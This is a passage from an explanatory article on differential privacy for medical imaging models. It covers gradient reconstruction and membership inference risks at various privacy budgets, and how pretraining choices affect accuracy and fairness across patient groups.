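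A simplified example shows how a reconstruction attack can fail at such a budget. Suppose the gradient is a copy of a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, clipped to length 1. Each of its 50,176 values then has a typical size of about 0.0045. In the skin image test at ε = 1 billion, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 times the clipping limit. That is more than four times the size of a typical pixel here, so the noise would hide the picture. But an attacker who already has the image can check for its whole pattern at once. That signal is 50 times the noise's standard deviation, so the attacker could easily tell that the image was in the training data.

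The 0% figures also depend on the definition of success, which was an SSIM above 0.8. A reconstruction that scored 0.7 would count as a failure, though other studies treat much lower scores as leaks. Without differential privacy, the 100% figure depends on a batch size of one, and with the real batch size of 3,328 the attack recovered fewer than 5% of the RadImageNet images.

More importantly, the attacker knew nothing about what scans usually look like. Schwethelm and colleagues, including Ziller, tested an attacker who had this knowledge. The attack extracts a noisy image from the gradient and uses a diffusion model to remove the noise.

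They tested it mainly on everyday pictures and faces, and described the noise with a signal-to-noise ratio. A lower ratio means more privacy, and the example above has a ratio of 50. At 5 or below, the reconstructions were no closer to the originals than unrelated pictures. Between 5 and about 20, the reconstructions differed from the originals but often shared broad features such as a person's gender. Above that, the reconstructions recovered substantial content.

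The attack did worse than predicted by an existing theoretical analysis that assumes the attacker has the true image among 256 candidates, and better than predicted by another that assumes no prior knowledge.

The ordinary budgets in the medical study, with ε of 32 or less, correspond to ratios below 4, where the diffusion attack failed. The enormous budgets correspond to ratios between about 19 and 185, where the attack recovered at least broad features of everyday pictures. The comparison is rough because neither study ran the attack on the three medical datasets, but it suggests that the enormous budgets looked safe partly because the attacker was poorly informed.

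Schwethelm and colleagues tried to reconstruct chest X-rays using a diffusion model trained on everyday pictures. The model did worse than on pictures similar to its training data, but its reconstructions were still reasonable when there was little noise. The researchers didn't test a model trained on X-rays, which would probably have done better.

They also suggest that an attacker without the original image could generate several reconstructions and trust the features that appear in all of them. This seems less reliable for medical images. Every reconstruction of a chest X-ray will show ribs and a heart because the diffusion model has learned to generate them, so agreement between reconstructions is informative only for features that vary between patients.

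Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks could come closer to the worst case, and they warn against treating their results as permission to use a budget of any size. Their advice to use a very large budget rather than no differential privacy still seems sensible, because some noise protects better than none, but a hospital shouldn't describe the result as a privacy guarantee.

### The cost in accuracy

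At ε = 1, Ziller and colleagues' models were barely better than guessing on skin images and almost never found the liver tumours. All of the models started from random parameters, which makes private training much harder. Developers can reduce this loss of performance by starting from a network that has already learned from other images.

*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) compared five starting points on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. The table gives average AUCs for recognising five findings. The last column is for whichever sex or age group had the lowest AUC.

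| Starting point | No privacy | ε of at most 1 | Worst group, ε of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 0.639 | 0.521 | 0.498 |
| Everyday pictures with labels | 0.846 | 0.668 | 0.613 |
| Everyday pictures without labels | 0.857 | 0.732 | 0.663 |
| Other chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.782 |
| Other chest X-rays, trained privately | 0.844 | 0.772 | 0.697 |

The four pretrained networks performed similarly without differential privacy, but under strict privacy the one pretrained on chest X-rays performed far better than the others, probably because it had less left to learn from the noisy gradients. The gap was largest on VinDr-CXR, which had only 12,000 training images. There, strict privacy lowered the AUC from 0.943 to 0.905 for the network pretrained on chest X-rays, and from 0.885 to 0.594 for the one pretrained on labelled everyday pictures.

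But the other chest X-rays also belong to patients, and the guarantee in the fourth row doesn't cover them. Extending protection to them, as in the fifth row, lowers AUC by about another 5 points. Even then, the ε for that first stage was 7.93 per image, which rules out very little membership inference.

Training only a small set of added parameters helped on both datasets where the researchers tried it. When training started from chest X-rays, this approach roughly halved the loss caused by strict privacy.

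Differential privacy could reduce accuracy most for small patient groups. A model tends to make larger errors on unusual patients, so their gradients are larger and clipping shrinks them more. If there are only a few such patients, the added noise can mask what remains. Unusual patients are often also the most exposed to membership inference, so the protection they need may make their own diagnoses less accurate.

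The evidence on how strict privacy affects different age groups is mixed. In the 2026 study, patients aged 70 or over were the worst-served group in 20 of 25 comparisons under strict privacy. With the best starting point, however, strict privacy widened the average gap between age groups only from 3.9 to 4.4 points. The model that started from random parameters had the narrowest gap, but this was because it was close to guessing for everyone.

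Patients under 30 were the smallest age group in the 2024 study, supplying less than 3% of the training X-rays, but their AUC was the highest at every privacy budget, perhaps because their X-rays are easier to read. At ε = 0.29, their AUC fell from 0.916 to 0.865, while the AUC for patients aged 80 or over fell from 0.882 to 0.813. The drop in AUC for each condition was also unrelated to how many X-rays showed it, and was larger for conditions that were already hard to diagnose.

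The review cites only five studies that explicitly looked for unequal effects on patient groups. The 2026 study could not examine race or ethnicity because its data didn't include them, so it can't show how much differential privacy would disadvantage Black patients, who were overrepresented among the highest-risk records in the Knolle audit.
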